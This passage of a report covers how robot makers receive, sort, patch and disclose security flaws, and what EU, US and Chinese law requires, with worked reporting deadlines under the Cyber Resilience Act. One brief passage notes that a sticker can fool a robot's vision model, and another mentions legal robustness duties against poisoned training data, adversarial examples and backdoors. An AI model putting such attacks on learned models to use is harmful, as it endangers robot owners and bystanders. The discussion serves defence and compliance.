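1. **Receive reports.** The maker publishes a contact address and a policy that tells researchers how it will handle their findings. It can also pay rewards.
2. **Sort them.** Engineers reproduce the flaw and check which models contain the faulty part. A software bill of materials, which lists every component in the product, makes this much quicker. Flaws that let a stranger move the robot come first.
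3. **Patch.** The maker tests the update on real robots, sends it to a few customers, and then releases it to everyone.
4. **Tell owners.** A notice lists the affected versions and explains what to do until the update is installed, such as turning off Bluetooth.
5. **Support old models.** The maker announces in advance when updates will end, so that owners can plan to isolate or replace the robot.

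AI puts the most pressure on the second step, because agents can produce reports faster than a small company can check them. Researchers can help by including evidence that the flaw is real. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act notes that researchers may face criminal liability in some member states, and encourages governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting them.

Learned models are harder to patch than ordinary programs. An engineer can add a missing login check with a few lines of code, but may have to retrain a vision model that a sticker can fool. Retraining can change the model's outputs on ordinary images, so the maker has to repeat all the earlier tests.

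### What the law requires

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it address learned models? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force since 11 September 2026; most others start on 11 December 2027 | Only through its link to the EU's AI Act |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 | Yes, if they perform a safety function and have "self-evolving" behaviour |
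| ISO 10218:2025 | Published; voluntary unless a contract or law requires it | No specific requirements |
| US Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act and California's connected-device law | In force | No |
| China's rules on flaws in network products | In force since September 2021 | No |

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Act covers hardware and software that people can connect to a device or network, which includes most robots sold in the EU. It can also cover a cloud service if the maker is responsible for the service and the robot needs it for one of its functions, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of official guidance.

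A maker must already report any flaw that it knows attackers are exploiting, and any severe security incident. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines. Suppose the inspection robot's maker learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December that attackers are using a flaw:

- it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday;
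- it must send a fuller notice with a first assessment by 9 a.m. on Thursday;
- if a patch is ready on 21 December, it must send a final report by 4 January.

For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notice. These deadlines do not apply to a flaw that only a researcher has found, so the makers of the lawnmower, exoskeleton and window cleaner would not have to report the 38 flaws unless they learned that someone was exploiting them.

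From December 2027, Article 13 of the Act will also require makers to:

- assess the cybersecurity risks, including risks to users' health and safety;
- check that parts from other suppliers do not weaken the product;
- handle flaws for as long as they expect people to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter;
- keep each security update available for at least ten years, or until support ends if that is later;
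- tell buyers the month and year when support will end;
- have a policy for receiving reports of flaws.

A reply like Hypershell's would probably conflict with the last of these duties if it came from a maker that sold new robots in the EU after that date.

Robots already on the market get less protection. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, explains that the reporting duty applies to them and continues even after support ends. Most of the other duties apply only if somebody substantially modifies the robot after 11 December 2027. Anyone buying an inspection robot before then should write the length of support into the contract.

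*Certifying Ghosts* argues that AI has already undermined the Act. A maker assesses a product once, before selling it, but a cheaper or better attacking agent may find a new flaw a week later, and the certificate would then no longer reflect the risk. The objection has merit because a new attack tool does not count as a modification and so does not trigger another assessment. However, makers must also test products regularly throughout the support period. According to Orrick, the European Commission's July 2026 guidance says they must review those tests as new threats appear. The guidance is not legally binding, and it is not yet clear how strictly authorities will enforce the duty.

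The Cyber Resilience Act contains no tests for adversarial patches or backdoors, and refers to the EU's AI Act for those. Article 15 of the AI Act, which is taking effect in stages, requires "high-risk" AI systems to withstand attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples. A robot in that category will meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its maker documents the necessary level of protection. The Commission has deferred detailed guidance on how the two laws apply together.

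#### Machinery and industrial robots

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, deals with the physical results of an attack. Connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard, and control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create one. The machine must also keep evidence of changes to its safety software.

An outside body has to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. On the inspection robot, the camera model that stops the robot for people performs a safety function, but a model that only reads gauges does not. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that stops learning before the robot goes on sale, as many walking controllers do.

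The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. It was written for robot arms and the workplaces around them, so it does not fit a walking robot that has no arm.

#### The United States and China

The US relies more on purchasing rules and state laws. The Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020 sets security standards for connected devices that federal agencies buy. California requires makers to give connected devices "reasonable" security features, such as a different starting password for each device. California's law targets the kind of weakness that exposed the Hookii fleet.

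Chinese makers must report a flaw to the government within two days of learning of it, even if nobody has exploited it. The rules also restrict researchers from publishing details before a fix exists and from sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say some East Asian makers cite regulations when they decline to work with outside researchers. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks in general terms but sets no test for a robot's learned models.
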